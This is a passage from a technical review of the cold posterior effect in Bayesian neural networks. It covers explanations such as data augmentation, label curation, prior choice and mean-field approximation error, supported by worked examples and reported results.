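Cooling raised accuracy by about four percentage points with augmentation and lowered it by two to three without, regardless of the normalisation. Wenzel and colleagues had already reported a hint of this in an appendix to the original paper. Without augmentation or batch normalisation, accuracy was 87.8% at T = 0.019 and 87.1% at T = 1, with almost identical log loss.

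Izmailov and colleagues concluded that the effect is largely an artefact of data augmentation. The evidence is strong for this network on CIFAR-10, although a comparison of two temperatures cannot rule out a mild effect at temperatures between them. The problem remains in practice, because the best result in the table comes from a cold posterior with augmentation, and few people would give up augmentation to make T = 1 optimal.

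### Augmentation as a faulty likelihood

Augmentation changes the likelihood because the training loss averages over the altered versions of each image. If an image x has K equally likely versions x₁, …, x_K, it contributes the factor

∏ p(y | x_k, θ)^(1/K)

to the likelihood. Each version's likelihood is raised to the power 1/K, which makes it less informative. Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2022 that augmentation softens the likelihood in this way and leads to underconfidence, so a cold posterior partly restores what it removes.

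The right correction is hard to determine. Wenzel and colleagues padded each photograph by four pixels and cropped it at random. If the padding is on every side, this gives 9 × 9 positions, and flipping doubles that to 162 versions. Treating all 162 as independent observations would raise the factor above to the power 162, while counting them as one observation would leave it unchanged. Shifted copies of one photograph are far from independent, but they do show that shifting a photograph doesn't change its label, so the right power is presumably between 1 and 162.

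The factor is also not a proper probability. Suppose a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for one version of an image and 0.4 for another, with "dog" as the only alternative. The factor is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.60 for "cat" and √(0.1 × 0.6) = 0.24 for "dog", and these sum to only 0.84. Averaging the probabilities instead gives 0.65 and 0.35, which sum to 1.

Nabarro and colleagues built normalised likelihoods for augmented data in 2022, and the cold posterior effect persisted. The lack of normalisation therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Each photograph is still counted as one observation in a normalised likelihood, which may understate the information its augmented versions provide.

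Noci and colleagues (2021) concluded from their experiments that data augmentation is sufficient but not necessary to produce the cold posterior effect, so other causes must contribute in some settings.

### Labels kept only when annotators agree

Laurence Aitchison proposed in 2021 that the way people assemble image datasets makes the usual likelihood wrong. Suppose S annotators label each image independently, and the curators keep the image only if all of them agree. If the network gives class y probability p_y, then

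Pr(all choose y) = p_y^S,

Pr(they disagree) = 1 − Σ p_k^S.

The label of a surviving image therefore contributes p_y^S to the likelihood, which is the same as using a learning rate of w = S. With three annotators, an image that is a cat with probability 0.9 survives 73% of the time, while an image that is equally likely to be a cat or a dog survives 25% of the time.

If one network gives the recorded label probability 0.9 and another gives it 0.6, the usual likelihood favours the first by a factor of 1.5, but the likelihood of three annotators agreeing on that label favours it by 1.5³ ≈ 3.4. A researcher who ignores the curation therefore underweights the evidence, and cooling the posterior compensates for this.

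Wenzel and colleagues pointed out that the powers p_k^(1/T) do not sum to 1 over the classes, so they do not form a likelihood on their own. In Aitchison's model, the missing probability belongs to an additional outcome, which occurs whenever the annotators disagree and the curators discard the image. Wenzel and colleagues had dismissed adding such an outcome as non-Bayesian because they thought it could never occur.

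The formula is exact only for the joint event that an image survives and receives its label. An analyst who sees only the surviving images should also divide by the network's overall probability of agreement. That probability depends on the weights, so dividing by it partly offsets the preference for confident networks.

Curation can cause a cold posterior effect, but there is little evidence that it is the main cause in the standard benchmarks. Noci and colleagues produced the effect by curating artificial data more strictly, but they did not find it in a real curated dataset. In the retest on CIFAR-10, the labels were equally curated with and without augmentation, yet cooling helped only with augmentation.

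### Understated certainty about labels

In 2020, Ben Adlam and colleagues gave a related explanation that doesn't depend on how the labels were collected. People who know CIFAR-10 expect a second annotator to confirm almost every label. The usual priors favour functions that imply much noisier labels, so the posterior remains too uncertain about the labels of the training images.

A single image with two possible classes illustrates the argument. Let p be the probability that an annotator calls it a cat, and give p a Beta(a, a) prior, with density proportional to p^(a−1)(1 − p)^(a−1). After one annotator has said "cat", the probability that the next will agree is

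(a + 1) / (2a + 1).

With a = 1, which makes all values of p equally likely, this is only 67%. Raising the likelihood to the power w with the same prior gives (w + 1)/(w + 2), which is 95.5% for w = 20. Setting a = 0.05 with the ordinary likelihood also gives 95.5%, because this prior is concentrated near 0 and 1. An analyst can express the same expectation about the next label by giving the data more weight or by choosing such a prior.

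The equivalence is more complete in linear regression with normal noise, where dividing the log-posterior by T gives the same posterior as multiplying both the prior variance and the assumed noise variance by T. Adlam and colleagues similarly showed that in Gaussian process regression, the posterior at any temperature matches an ordinary posterior under a modified prior.

In classification, overstated label noise is at least partly a fault of the prior, though researchers often attribute it to the likelihood. A softmax output can already represent near-certainty, but the prior makes near-certain functions too improbable. Kapoor and colleagues addressed the problem through the likelihood, using a Dirichlet model with an adjustable level of label noise, and matched or exceeded the performance of cold posteriors without changing the temperature. In their review, Arbel and colleagues more cautiously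 say that modelling this noise correctly removes only part of the cold-posterior effect.

### Changing the prior

If the prior is the problem, a better one should make T = 1 competitive. *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (Fortuin et al., 2022) tested this, first examining the weights of conventionally trained networks. The weights of fully connected networks had heavier tails than a normal distribution, and neighbouring weights within a filter were strongly correlated in convolutional networks.

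An isotropic Gaussian prior has neither heavy tails nor correlations between weights. Its log density is 50 lower at ten standard deviations from zero than at zero, whereas that of a Laplace distribution with the same standard deviation is only 14 lower. If good functions need a few large weights, the Gaussian prior can make them extremely improbable. Fortuin and colleagues found that heavy-tailed priors weakened the cold posterior effect in fully connected networks. Correlated priors improved the performance of convolutional networks, but the cold posterior effect became slightly stronger in ResNets. A prior that resembles trained weights more closely therefore does not guarantee a well-behaved posterior at T = 1.

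*Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) compared normal, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t priors on three image datasets without data augmentation, using seven approximate inference methods and temperatures from 1 down to one ten-millionth. The curves across temperatures nearly coincided for the four priors. The choice of approximation affected the strength of the cold posterior effect much more.

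This is consistent with the earlier result, which came from a sampler. In the 2022 experiments, mean-field variational inference also showed little sensitivity to the prior. A crude approximation may hide differences that a more accurate one would reveal. Cheng and colleagues also kept the settings of each prior fixed and tested only simple families with independent weights. They warn against concluding that priors are unimportant.

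*Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (Marek and colleagues, 2024) instead puts the prior on predictions. Its "DirClip" prior favours networks that give any one class a high probability. It resembles the Beta(0.05, 0.05) prior in the example above, but its density is capped because it would otherwise grow without bound as a probability approaches zero. At T = 1, this prior nearly matched the performance of a cold posterior. The paper also derives a prior that approximates a cold likelihood more directly, but the resulting posterior is difficult to sample from.

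DirClip's success supports the label-certainty explanation, because this prior adds little except confidence. It also shows why changing the scale or tails of a weight prior may not be enough, since the missing belief is about labels.

### Cold posteriors in reinforcement learning

Image classification has dominated this debate, so a test in a different field is valuable. van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025), in *Priors Matter*, studied Bayesian deep Q-learning, in which a network learns to play a game by estimating Q(s, a), the total future reward after taking action a in state s. If the action earns reward r and leads to state s′, the estimate should agree with r plus the discounted value of the best next action. The difference is the temporal difference error,

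δ = Q(s, a) − r − γ max Q(s′, a′),

where γ is a discount factor and the maximum is over the next action a′. The usual Bayesian version treats these errors as normal noise with a fixed variance.

The researchers ran ten sampling chains in parallel and periodically let one sampled network choose the actions. They compared five temperatures between 0 and 1 on four small MinAtar arcade games, with 50 runs each. Lower temperatures gave higher scores, even on Breakout, where the researchers had chosen the settings to work well at T = 1. A cold posterior also did better on Deep Sea, a task that requires exploration, where one might expect an overconfident player to fail. The researchers used no data augmentation, so it cannot explain these results.

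To test the prior, they replaced the normal distribution with a Laplace distribution of the same standard deviation and changed nothing else. Scores at T = 1 improved significantly. They then fitted a flexible distribution to each layer's weights in networks trained on other games and used it as the prior for the MinAtar games. This improved scores again and almost closed the gap between T = 1 and T = 0 in three of the four games. Neither prior made much difference at T = 0. The shape of the weight prior therefore contributed to the cold posterior effect in this setting.

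The likelihood was wrong too. Van der Vaart and colleagues collected 8,192 temporal difference errors from trained networks in each of 19 environments and tested whether they followed any normal or logistic distribution. The test rejected both distributions in every environment. With samples this large, a discrepancy of about one percentage point in the cumulative probabilities is enough to reject a distribution, but the shape of the error distribution also differed greatly between environments.

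With the learned prior, fitting the likelihood to each game's actual errors gave far lower scores than using a normal likelihood. Under the fitted likelihood, T = 1 beat T = 0 in three games, and in the fourth, Asterix, the network learned nothing. The fitted densities had sharp peaks, which probably made the loss hard to optimise, and the errors early in training looked nothing like those at the end. T = 1 therefore won because T = 0 did so badly, and its win is weak evidence that a better likelihood removes the cold posterior effect.

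Game scores also measure uncertainty indirectly, because the posterior determines which actions the player tries and therefore which data it collects. A prior can raise the score by improving exploration without making any forecast better calibrated.

### Underfitting, and when a warm posterior is better

Zhang (2024), in *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, argues that misspecification causes the effect only when it makes the posterior underfit, meaning that another posterior would fit both the training data and new data better. The argument, which Zhang developed with three co-authors, uses the learning rate w, which leaves the prior alone. Let G(w) be the training loss −log p(D | θ), averaged over the posterior with learning rate w. Then

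dG/dw = −Var(log p(D | θ)),

where the variance is over the same posterior. A variance cannot be negative, so increasing w never raises the average training loss. If increasing w above 1 also lowers the loss on new data, there is a posterior that does better on both, and the ordinary one underfits by this definition.

Zhang also derives a condition for w = 1 to be optimal. Suppose we update the posterior on one more observation from the true process. If, averaged over possible new observations, this leaves the posterior's average loss on the original training data unchanged, then a small change in w does not change the expected test loss. If the update lowers the loss on the original data, increasing w will lower the expected test loss. A cold posterior effect of this kind therefore means that the posterior underfits the training data.

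The underfitting account describes the effect more than it explains it. Training loss always falls as w rises, so if raising w also improves predictions on new data, the posterior was underfitting by definition. The account is still useful because it rules out an error that makes the posterior fit the training data too closely. It is also consistent with the proposed mechanisms of augmentation, curation and overstated label noise, all of which give the data too little weight. Zhang demonstrates the effect in linear regression with more weights than observations, where the posterior can be computed exactly, so the effect can occur without approximation errors.

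Zhang argues that larger models should show a weaker cold posterior effect because they can fit the data more closely. Wenzel and colleagues found the opposite on CIFAR-10, where deeper and wider fully connected networks had lower optimal temperatures. But their experiment changed the prior over functions along with the network's capacity, because they gave every weight a standard normal prior at every size, and such a prior allows larger functions as a network gets wider.

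Zhang also shows that changing w amounts to using a different likelihood and prior. The new likelihood is p(y | x, θ)^w, rescaled to sum to 1 over the possible outcomes. The scaling factors become part of the prior, which then depends on the training inputs but not on their labels. For two classes and a network that gives one of them probability p, the new prior multiplies the old one by

p^w + (1 − p)^w

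for each training image. With w = 2, this factor is 0.68 for p = 0.8 and 0.98 for p = 0.99. Over 100 images, the new prior favours the more confident network by a factor of about 8 × 10¹⁵, whether or not its predictions are correct.

Zhang concludes that adjusting the temperature is a fully Bayesian way to choose a better model. This is true of the posterior over weights, but the forecasts still use the original likelihood. Someone who believed the sharper likelihood would also use it to predict new outcomes.

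Misspecification can also make a warm posterior, with T above 1, predict better. Zhang uses linear regression to show that a wrong model can overfit as well as underfit, and the normal model with unit variance is a simple example of overfitting. If the true variance is 4 and the prior is flat, the formula for the best temperature gives

T* = (4/n + 4 − 1) / (1/n) = 3n + 4,

which is 304 for 100 observations. If the true variance is ¼ instead, T* is negative and T = 0 is best. The same likelihood can therefore produce a warm or a cold optimum, depending on whether it understates or overstates the noise.

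At T = 304, the forecast for a new observation has the right variance, 4.04, but the 95% interval for the mean extends 3.4 on either side instead of the correct 0.39. The higher temperature corrects the forecast by adding uncertainty about the mean to make up for the missing noise. A temperature chosen for good predictions can therefore make the uncertainty about the parameter badly wrong.

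## How approximate inference can look like misspecification

Every experiment that lowers the temperature of a large network uses an approximate posterior. The approximation could therefore make the best temperature fall below 1, even if the prior and likelihood are right. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) prove in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* that this happens in linear regression with mean-field variational inference. Linear regression is a good test case because its exact posterior has a formula.

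### Right mean, wrong variances

Mean-field variational inference replaces the posterior with independent normal distributions, one for each weight. Let the exact posterior be normal with mean μ, and let A be the inverse of its covariance matrix. The method chooses means m and variances d to minimise the KL divergence from the approximation to the posterior, which is, up to a constant,

½(μ − m)ᵀA(μ − m) + ½ Σⱼ (Aⱼⱼdⱼ − log dⱼ).

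The first term is smallest at m = μ, so the approximation has the right mean. Setting the derivative of the second term to zero gives dⱼ = 1/Aⱼⱼ. This is the variance of weight j when all the other weights are known exactly, so it is usually too small.

Odgers and colleagues describe the error in terms of the eigenvalues of the exact covariance matrix, which are the posterior variances along its principal directions. The exact variance of a weight is a weighted arithmetic mean of these eigenvalues. The mean-field variance is their harmonic mean with the same weighting, so it never exceeds the exact variance, because a harmonic mean is at most the arithmetic mean.

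Take the earlier model f(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, with standard normal priors and noise of variance 1, and suppose there are four observations, all at the input (1, 1). Then

A = [ 5  4 ]
  [ 4  5 ].

The exact posterior variance is 1/9 along the direction (1, 1) and 1 along (1, −1), where the data give no information. The exact variance of each weight is (1/9 + 1)/2 ≈ 0.56, while its mean-field variance is 1/5, the harmonic mean of 1/9 and 1.

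| Quantity | Exact variance | Mean-field variance | Coverage of the mean-field 95% interval | Temperature that corrects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ₁ | 0.56 | 0.20 | 76% | 2.8 |
| f at (1, 1) | 0.22 | 0.40 | 99% | 0.56 |
| f at (1, −1) | 2.00 | 0.40 | 62% | 5.0 |

The approximation understates the uncertainty about each weight but overstates the uncertainty about predictions for inputs like the training data. The data determine the sum θ₁ + θ₂ fairly precisely, so in the exact posterior a high θ₁ goes with a low θ₂, and the errors in the two weights largely cancel in the sum. The approximation misses this cancellation because it treats the weights as independent.

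Odgers and colleagues prove the same result for any linear regression with normal noise and an isotropic Gaussian prior. Let σ² be the noise variance, α² the prior variance and n the number of observations. Averaged over the training inputs, the mean-field variance of the function exceeds the exact one by

(σ²/(nα²)) × (sum of the exact weight variances − sum of the mean-field weight variances).

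The bracket is never negative, so an approximation that understates the uncertainty about the weights must overstate it, on average, at the training inputs. In the example, the formula gives (1.11 − 0.40)/4 = 0.18, which matches the difference between 0.40 and 0.22. The approximation can still be overconfident at individual training inputs.

### Cooling for familiar inputs, warming for unfamiliar ones

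In this model, setting the temperature to T multiplies every mean-field variance by T and leaves the mean unchanged. At T = 0.56, the forecast at (1, 1) is correct, but the variance at (1, −1) falls from 0.40 to 0.22, when it should be 2. Correcting that variance would take T = 5, so no single temperature works for both inputs. Raising the learning rate w would also shrink the variances, but it would move the mean away from its correct value, so Odgers and colleagues prefer to shrink them with the temperature.

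The overstatement grows with the number of weights. Suppose the model has 1,024 weights instead of two, and the four training inputs have the same length as before but equal entries in all 1,024 positions. At a training input, the exact variance of the function is still 0.22. The mean-field approximation has the right mean, but its variance is 1.98, almost the prior variance of 2. Each weight's harmonic mean now includes 1,023 directions that the data do not constrain and only one that they do. The best temperature for familiar inputs falls to 0.11, while for inputs at right angles to the training data it is about 1.

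Odgers and colleagues prove that the mean-field variance approaches the prior variance as the number of weights grows, but their proof holds the exact variance along the data direction fixed. If every input entry stayed at 1 instead, adding weights would make the inputs longer and therefore more informative. The mean-field variance would then stay at a fifth of the prior variance, though it would still be about 820 times the exact variance.

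Their simulations with 2 and 1,024 weights, averaged over 10,000 repetitions, show the same pattern in test log loss. With 1,024 weights, cooling too much did far less harm than not cooling at all. The example shows why. In the units used earlier, the exact forecast of a new observation has an expected loss of 1.20. Ignoring the uncertainty about the weights, at T = 0, raises the loss to 1.22, while the mean-field forecast at T = 1 has a loss of 1.50. A researcher who saw only these losses might well blame the prior, although the prior is exactly right.

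The researchers also tested regression datasets from the UCI repository, a standard collection, using 500 fixed nonlinear features of the inputs. They sorted each dataset by one input and held out part of the range as unfamiliar test points. Over 15 random splits, they looked for the temperature at which the mean-field forecasts came closest to the exact ones. It was below 1 for familiar points on every measure of closeness, and always higher for unfamiliar points, often above 1. Real data do not come from the model's prior, but a wrong prior cannot explain the difference between the mean-field and exact forecasts, because both come from the same model.

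### Evidence from networks

The proof does not cover networks with hidden layers, for which Odgers and colleagues offer only a preliminary check. They fitted two networks to points on a sine curve with a mean-field method called IVON. The network with 512 units per layer gave much wider intervals around the data than the one with 16. This is what the theory predicts, but without the exact posteriors it is unclear how much of the extra width is an error.

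Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, prove a stronger result for networks with normal noise of fixed variance and activation functions such as tanh, whose output changes sign when the input does. As the width grows, the predictions of the best mean-field approximation converge to those of the prior, whatever the data, while the exact posterior still fits the data.

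The proof has two parts. The prior is itself a possible mean-field approximation, so the best one must score at least as well on the quantity that the method maximises, the average log-likelihood minus the KL divergence from the prior. This puts a limit on the divergence that does not depend on the width. However, moving the forecasts away from the prior requires more divergence in a wider network. For one hidden layer of M units, the mean forecast at x can differ from the prior mean by at most

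⅔ √((1 + |x|²/k)/M) × (divergence from the prior),

where k is the number of inputs. If |x|² = k, moving the forecast by 1 takes a divergence of at least 11 with 100 units and 106 with 10,000. With two observations, at −1 and +1, Coker and colleagues found that networks with more than 1,000 units had a mean forecast within about 0.01 of the prior's.

In these networks both the mean and the variance are wrong, so the error can resemble the effect of a prior that is too strong. The bounds are generally too loose to be useful at commonly used widths, and the result does not hold for ReLU networks, although those can also underfit.

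In *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks*, Rochussen and Fortuin (2026) measured the approximation error directly in a small ReLU network. They drew a dataset from the network's own prior, with normal noise of standard deviation 0.1, and used 10 million further draws from the prior to estimate log p(D). Variational methods maximise a lower bound on log p(D), and the gap is the KL divergence from the approximation to the exact posterior. The gap was large for the mean-field approximation, especially when the assumed noise was small. It was also large for a normal approximation that allowed correlations between all the weights, so assuming independent weights is not the only source of error. A method that works through the network layer by layer came much closer to the exact posterior.

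The lower bound was highest at a noise level above the true 0.1. An analyst who used it to choose the noise level would therefore get a wrong likelihood because the approximation was poor.

In a second experiment, Rochussen and Fortuin compared six inference methods on three kinds of artificial function and on rainfall in central Europe, with 16 test datasets for each. They ran every method with a standard prior and with a prior learned from many related datasets. The learned prior almost always improved the predictions, but the methods still differed considerably when they all used it. The network, prior and likelihood were then the same for all six, so the remaining differences must come from the inference.

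### Seven approximations and four priors

In the image-classification experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the four prior families made little difference, while the seven approximations differed a lot.

Two of the seven methods were mean-field: IVON and the older Bayes by Backprop. A third was the Laplace approximation with a diagonal curvature matrix, which ignores correlations between weights. The other four trained a group of networks together, with a term in the update that pushed apart their weights in two of the methods and their predictions in the other two. The researchers used small convolutional networks for MNIST and for FashionMNIST, a similar set of clothing images, and the larger ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. They ran each combination with three random seeds.

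The mean-field methods had a pronounced cold posterior effect, and even at their best temperatures they had the weakest overall results. The Laplace approximation had good log loss but poor expected calibration error. The groups of networks depended least on temperature, particularly when the method pushed their weights apart, and they often matched or beat conventional training.

A weak response to temperature does not show that a method is close to the exact posterior. A few networks that have all settled near peaks of the posterior may already behave like a cold posterior, so lowering the temperature changes little.

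The finding about priors is also limited, because Cheng and colleagues fixed the scale of each prior and so could not detect a scale that was wrong for all four families. In the linear model of the previous section, a prior variance 100 times too large moved the best temperature from 1 to 0.01. Changing the prior's family without changing its scale would leave most of that error.

The tuning may have affected the calibration results. For each combination of method, dataset, prior and temperature, the researchers tried between 8 and 18 training settings and kept the one with the highest validation accuracy. Accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest probability, so choosing by accuracy can select a badly calibrated network. The researchers attribute spikes in the Laplace approximation's log loss and calibration error to this selection method.

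### Why sampling studies found that the prior mattered

Fortuin and colleagues, in *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, used a sampler to show that heavy-tailed priors removed the cold posterior effect in fully connected networks. When they switched to mean-field inference on a ResNet-20, the prior hardly mattered. The results were much worse than with sampling on every measure except calibration, and particularly bad at the temperature that corresponds to Bayes' rule.

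They suspect that the mean-field approximation is too crude to show the effect of the prior. For example, if the data do not inform a weight, its exact posterior is its prior, so a Laplace prior with variance 1 leaves a 0.35% chance that the weight lies beyond ±4. The closest normal distribution, by the measure that variational inference uses, has variance π/4 ≈ 0.79 and lowers this chance to about 0.0006%. The approximation therefore removes the prior's heavy tails and makes such a weight even less likely than a standard normal prior would (0.006%).

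The two studies also used different networks. Heavy tails helped most clearly in fully connected networks, which Cheng and colleagues did not test. In the sampled convolutional networks on MNIST and FashionMNIST, the priors performed similarly at T = 1 and differed only at lower temperatures. Studies that use sampling do not always find a strong effect of the prior. With Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, Izmailov and colleagues got similar results from normal, logistic and mixture-of-normals priors, and changing the prior's scale made little difference.

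Fortuin and colleagues sampled the weights of a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and found that the cold posterior effect almost disappeared without data augmentation, in line with the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo results. Cheng and colleagues also left out augmentation but used mean-field inference, and the effect was pronounced. This suggests that the mean-field approximation caused the effect, although the two ResNets differed in size and the priors may have differed in scale.

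### What to hold fixed before blaming the prior

Researchers can test the approximation directly by changing only the inference method and keeping the network, prior, likelihood and training data the same. If the cold posterior effect disappears under more accurate inference, the approximation was probably the cause. They can also draw many simulated datasets from the model's own prior and likelihood. If the best temperature is still clearly below 1 on average, the only possible cause is the computation. Wenzel and colleagues ran a test of this kind on small networks and found no such error in their sampler.

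To test the prior, the researcher should change it while keeping the inference method the same, and check that the method is about equally accurate under each prior. Sampling studies can partly check this accuracy by comparing independent runs. The usual statistic, R̂, is close to 1 if the runs agree, and a common limit is 1.01. For the loss on test images, Fortuin and colleagues report values of at most 1.007 in fully connected networks but up to 1.125 in ResNets. Their finding that heavy-tailed priors helped in fully connected networks is therefore more secure than their finding that correlated priors strengthened the cold posterior effect in ResNets. Comparing the runs' predictions is better than comparing their weights, because two runs can have different weights that compute the same function. In the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo study, R̂ was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities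 on CIFAR-10, but it was very large for some weights.

The test inputs must stay the same too, because the same approximation can require cooling on familiar inputs and warming on unfamiliar ones. The measure of success also matters, because a temperature that improves accuracy may not improve calibration.

Good results at T = 1 do not show that the prior is right, because two errors can cancel. In the example with two weights, suppose the true weights have variance 0.2, so the prior variance of 1 is five times too large. At (1, −1), the function's true variance around the forecast of zero is 0.4. The mean-field approximation also gives 0.4, so its forecasts there are calibrated at T = 1. The exact posterior gives 2 and would need T = 0.2 to be calibrated. A researcher who switched from the approximation to exact sampling would see calibration get worse and might blame the sampler, even though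 the prior is at fault. A similar cancellation may help explain why Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did worse than mean-field inference on corrupted photographs.

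## Putting the prior on functions or learning it from data

People who know nothing about a network's weights can often judge its outputs, such as how large an outcome can get or how quickly it changes with an input. A function-space prior states such beliefs directly. Researchers usually write it as a Gaussian process, which needs only a mean function and a kernel, a formula for the covariance between the function's values at two inputs. A common kernel is

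k(x, x′) = α² exp(−|x − x′|²/l²),

where the amplitude α is the function's standard deviation at any single input, and the lengthscale l determines how quickly the function varies.

Two judgements about outputs are enough to set both numbers. Suppose an expert thinks that the average response to a dose, measured from a baseline, almost certainly lies between −3 and 3. Treating this range as two standard deviations either side gives α = 1.5. The expert also says that if the response at one dose were known to be zero, they would expect the response one unit away to lie between −1 and 1. The standard deviation of that second response would be α√(1 − exp(−2/l²)), and setting this to 0.5 gives l ≈ 4.1. The statistician can then ask the expert to check a further consequence of these values, which is that the response four units from the known dose could lie between about −2.8 and 2.8. Other kernels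 describe rougher or periodic functions.

### Fitting the weight prior to a Gaussian process

Tran, Rossi and colleagues (2020), in *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning*, keep a prior on the weights but adjust its settings until random networks resemble functions from a chosen Gaussian process. In the simplest version, the settings ψ are two variances per layer, one for the weights and one for the biases. For regression, the procedure repeats four steps:

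1. Choose 100 inputs, 70 from the training data and 30 at random from the input range.
2. Draw 128 functions from the Gaussian process and 128 networks from the weight prior, and record their values at those inputs.
3. Estimate the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of values.
4. Change ψ slightly to reduce that distance.

The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the values in one distribution to turn it into the other. It also equals

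max over φ of { E[φ(f)] under the Gaussian process − E[φ(f)] under the network prior },

where φ can be any function that never changes faster than its input. A second neural network represents φ, and it gets 200 training steps before each change to ψ. This calculation needs only samples from the two distributions. An older method minimised the KL divergence instead, which required an estimate of the entropy of the network's functions. In Tran and colleagues' comparison, its match improved for a few iterations and then got worse.

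Not every network can match every Gaussian process. If the output weights of the earlier network with two hidden units have prior variances s₁² and s₂², the function has variance s₁² at x = 1 and 16s₁² + 4s₂² at x = 4. Its standard deviation is therefore at least four times as large at x = 4 as at x = 1, but the kernel above makes the two equal. Tran and colleagues got good matches for many networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh. *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations* (2025) also fits the activation functions, which lets a shallow, wide network match the target closely.

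On most of the UCI regression datasets, the matched priors gave the best results, ahead of ensembles of five networks. For CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues sampled the weights of several convolutional networks without data augmentation. They also tried hierarchical priors, which treat each layer's variance as unknown.

| Prior or method | ResNet-20 accuracy | ResNet-20 log loss | VGG16 accuracy | VGG16 log loss |
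|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 85.3% | 0.498 | 81.5% | 0.581 |
| Standard normal, cooled | 87.7% | 0.396 | 82.3% | 0.540 |
| Normal, matched | 86.9% | 0.429 | 83.3% | 0.518 |
| Hierarchical, unmatched | 87.3% | 0.409 | 86.0% | 0.435 |
| Hierarchical, matched | 88.2% | 0.381 | 87.0% | 0.413 |
| Deep ensemble | 87.8% | 0.393 | 82.0% | 0.776 |

The matched hierarchical prior did best, and at the ordinary temperature it beat a cooled posterior with the standard normal prior. Of the 5.6 percentage points it gained over the standard normal prior on VGG16, 4.6 came from treating the variances as unknown and only 1 from matching the prior to the Gaussian process. Cooling helped the ResNet-20 in this table even without data augmentation, which complicates the explanation of cold posteriors by augmentation.

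The kernel for images hardly represents anyone's knowledge either. In a check on MNIST digits, Tran and colleagues chose an amplitude of 1 and a lengthscale of 256. Random networks drawn from the matched priors had average probabilities spread fairly evenly over the ten classes, whereas each network drawn from the standard normal prior favoured a single class. But if the pixels are standardised, the squared distance between two images averages at most 2 × 784 = 1,568, so the kernel gives their scores a correlation of about exp(−1,568/256²) ≈ 0.98. A function drawn from this Gaussian process therefore gives every image almost the same scores, and its probabilities look reasonable mainly because the amplitude is small. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of target is "essentially heuristic".

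The matched priors nevertheless performed well under shift. On the corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the ResNet-20 with the matched hierarchical prior had better accuracy and log loss than the deep ensemble at every intensity, whereas Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with an isotropic Gaussian prior had done worse than an ensemble in the earlier study. Neither accuracy nor log loss isolates calibration. The result also comes from a sampler, and Cheng and colleagues did not include functional or learned priors when they compared approximations that need less computation.

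Matching takes much less computation than searching for good variances by cross-validation. In a network with one hidden layer and four variances, trying nine values for each variance gives 6,561 combinations. Testing them all took over a day on 512 processor cores and found slightly better settings, while matching ran on a four-core laptop.

### Inference on functions and the infinite divergence

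Functional variational inference, which Shengyang Sun and colleagues introduced in 2018, does without a weight prior. It looks for the distribution Q over the network's functions that maximises

E_Q[log p(D | f)] − KL(Q, P),

where P is the Gaussian process prior. The divergence between two distributions over functions is the largest divergence, or the limit of ever larger ones, between their values at any finite set of inputs. Nobody can search all such sets, so Sun and colleagues used an average over random ones.

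Burt, Ober and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space*, proved that this divergence is infinite for almost any common network when P is a non-degenerate Gaussian process, meaning one that no finite set of basis functions can represent. A straight line shows why. Let

c = f(0) − 2f(1) + f(2).

The quantity c is zero for every straight line. Under the Gaussian process with α = 1.5 and l = 4.1, c is normal with variance 0.087, so it equals zero with probability zero. The KL divergence is infinite whenever Q gives positive probability to an event that has probability zero under P. A network with a million weights is far more flexible than a line, but its functions still form a surface with at most a million dimensions inside an infinite-dimensional space, and the Gaussian process gives that surface probability zero. Burt and colleagues found the same problem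 between two single-hidden-layer ReLU networks of different widths.

Averaging over random inputs can hide that the divergence is infinite, but it makes the penalty for departing from the prior too small. Burt and colleagues showed the effect in Bayesian linear regression, where the exact posterior is available for comparison. Every version that approximated the divergence with a limited set of inputs overfitted to some degree.

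One solution is to change the divergence. *Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks via Regularized KL-Divergence* (Cinquin and Bamler, 2024) in effect adds a little independent noise to the function values under both distributions. In the example, noise of variance 0.0001 in each value makes the divergence for c about 2.0, and variance 10⁻¹⁰ makes it about 8.9. The divergence for c grows without limit as the noise vanishes, but it is the same for every distribution over straight lines, so it does not affect which of them fits best. The paper also replaces the network with its linear approximation around the current weights, which makes Q a Gaussian process with a known formula.

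Their method had the best average rank among six Bayesian network methods on 11 regression datasets. On images, it was better calibrated than mean-field inference on MNIST, with an expected calibration error of 0.002 compared with 0.021, but worse on FashionMNIST, with 0.020 compared with 0.010. The results also depend on the inputs at which the method compares the network with the prior. On FashionMNIST, replacing random noise images with handwritten Japanese characters raised the accuracy of detecting unfamiliar images from 85% to 99.7%, but doubled the calibration error to 0.042.

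Cinquin, Pförtner and colleagues (2024), in *FSP-Laplace*, avoid comparing two distributions over functions at all. They first train a single network with the usual loss plus a penalty,

½ (f(C) − μ(C))ᵀ K⁻¹ (f(C) − μ(C)),

where C is a fresh random set of inputs at each step, μ is the prior mean and K is the matrix of kernel values for those inputs. With a zero mean, the kernel above and two inputs one unit apart, the penalty is 0.23 for a function with values 1 and 1, and 7.8 for one with values 1 and −1. It depends on the weights only through these values. After training, the researchers linearise the network and use the curvature of the whole loss to set the posterior's width, as in an ordinary Laplace approximation.

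This works well when somebody has a good kernel. An established kernel accurately describes monthly carbon dioxide levels at Mauna Loa in Hawaii from 1974 to 2024. With that kernel, the function-space method had a mean squared error of 8.9, compared with 28.3 for the ordinary Laplace approximation and 35.7 for the Gaussian process. Yet its log-likelihood was −6,015, far below the Gaussian process's −2,124, because all the networks underestimated the noise level in the likelihood, and the good prior on functions did not make up for that error.

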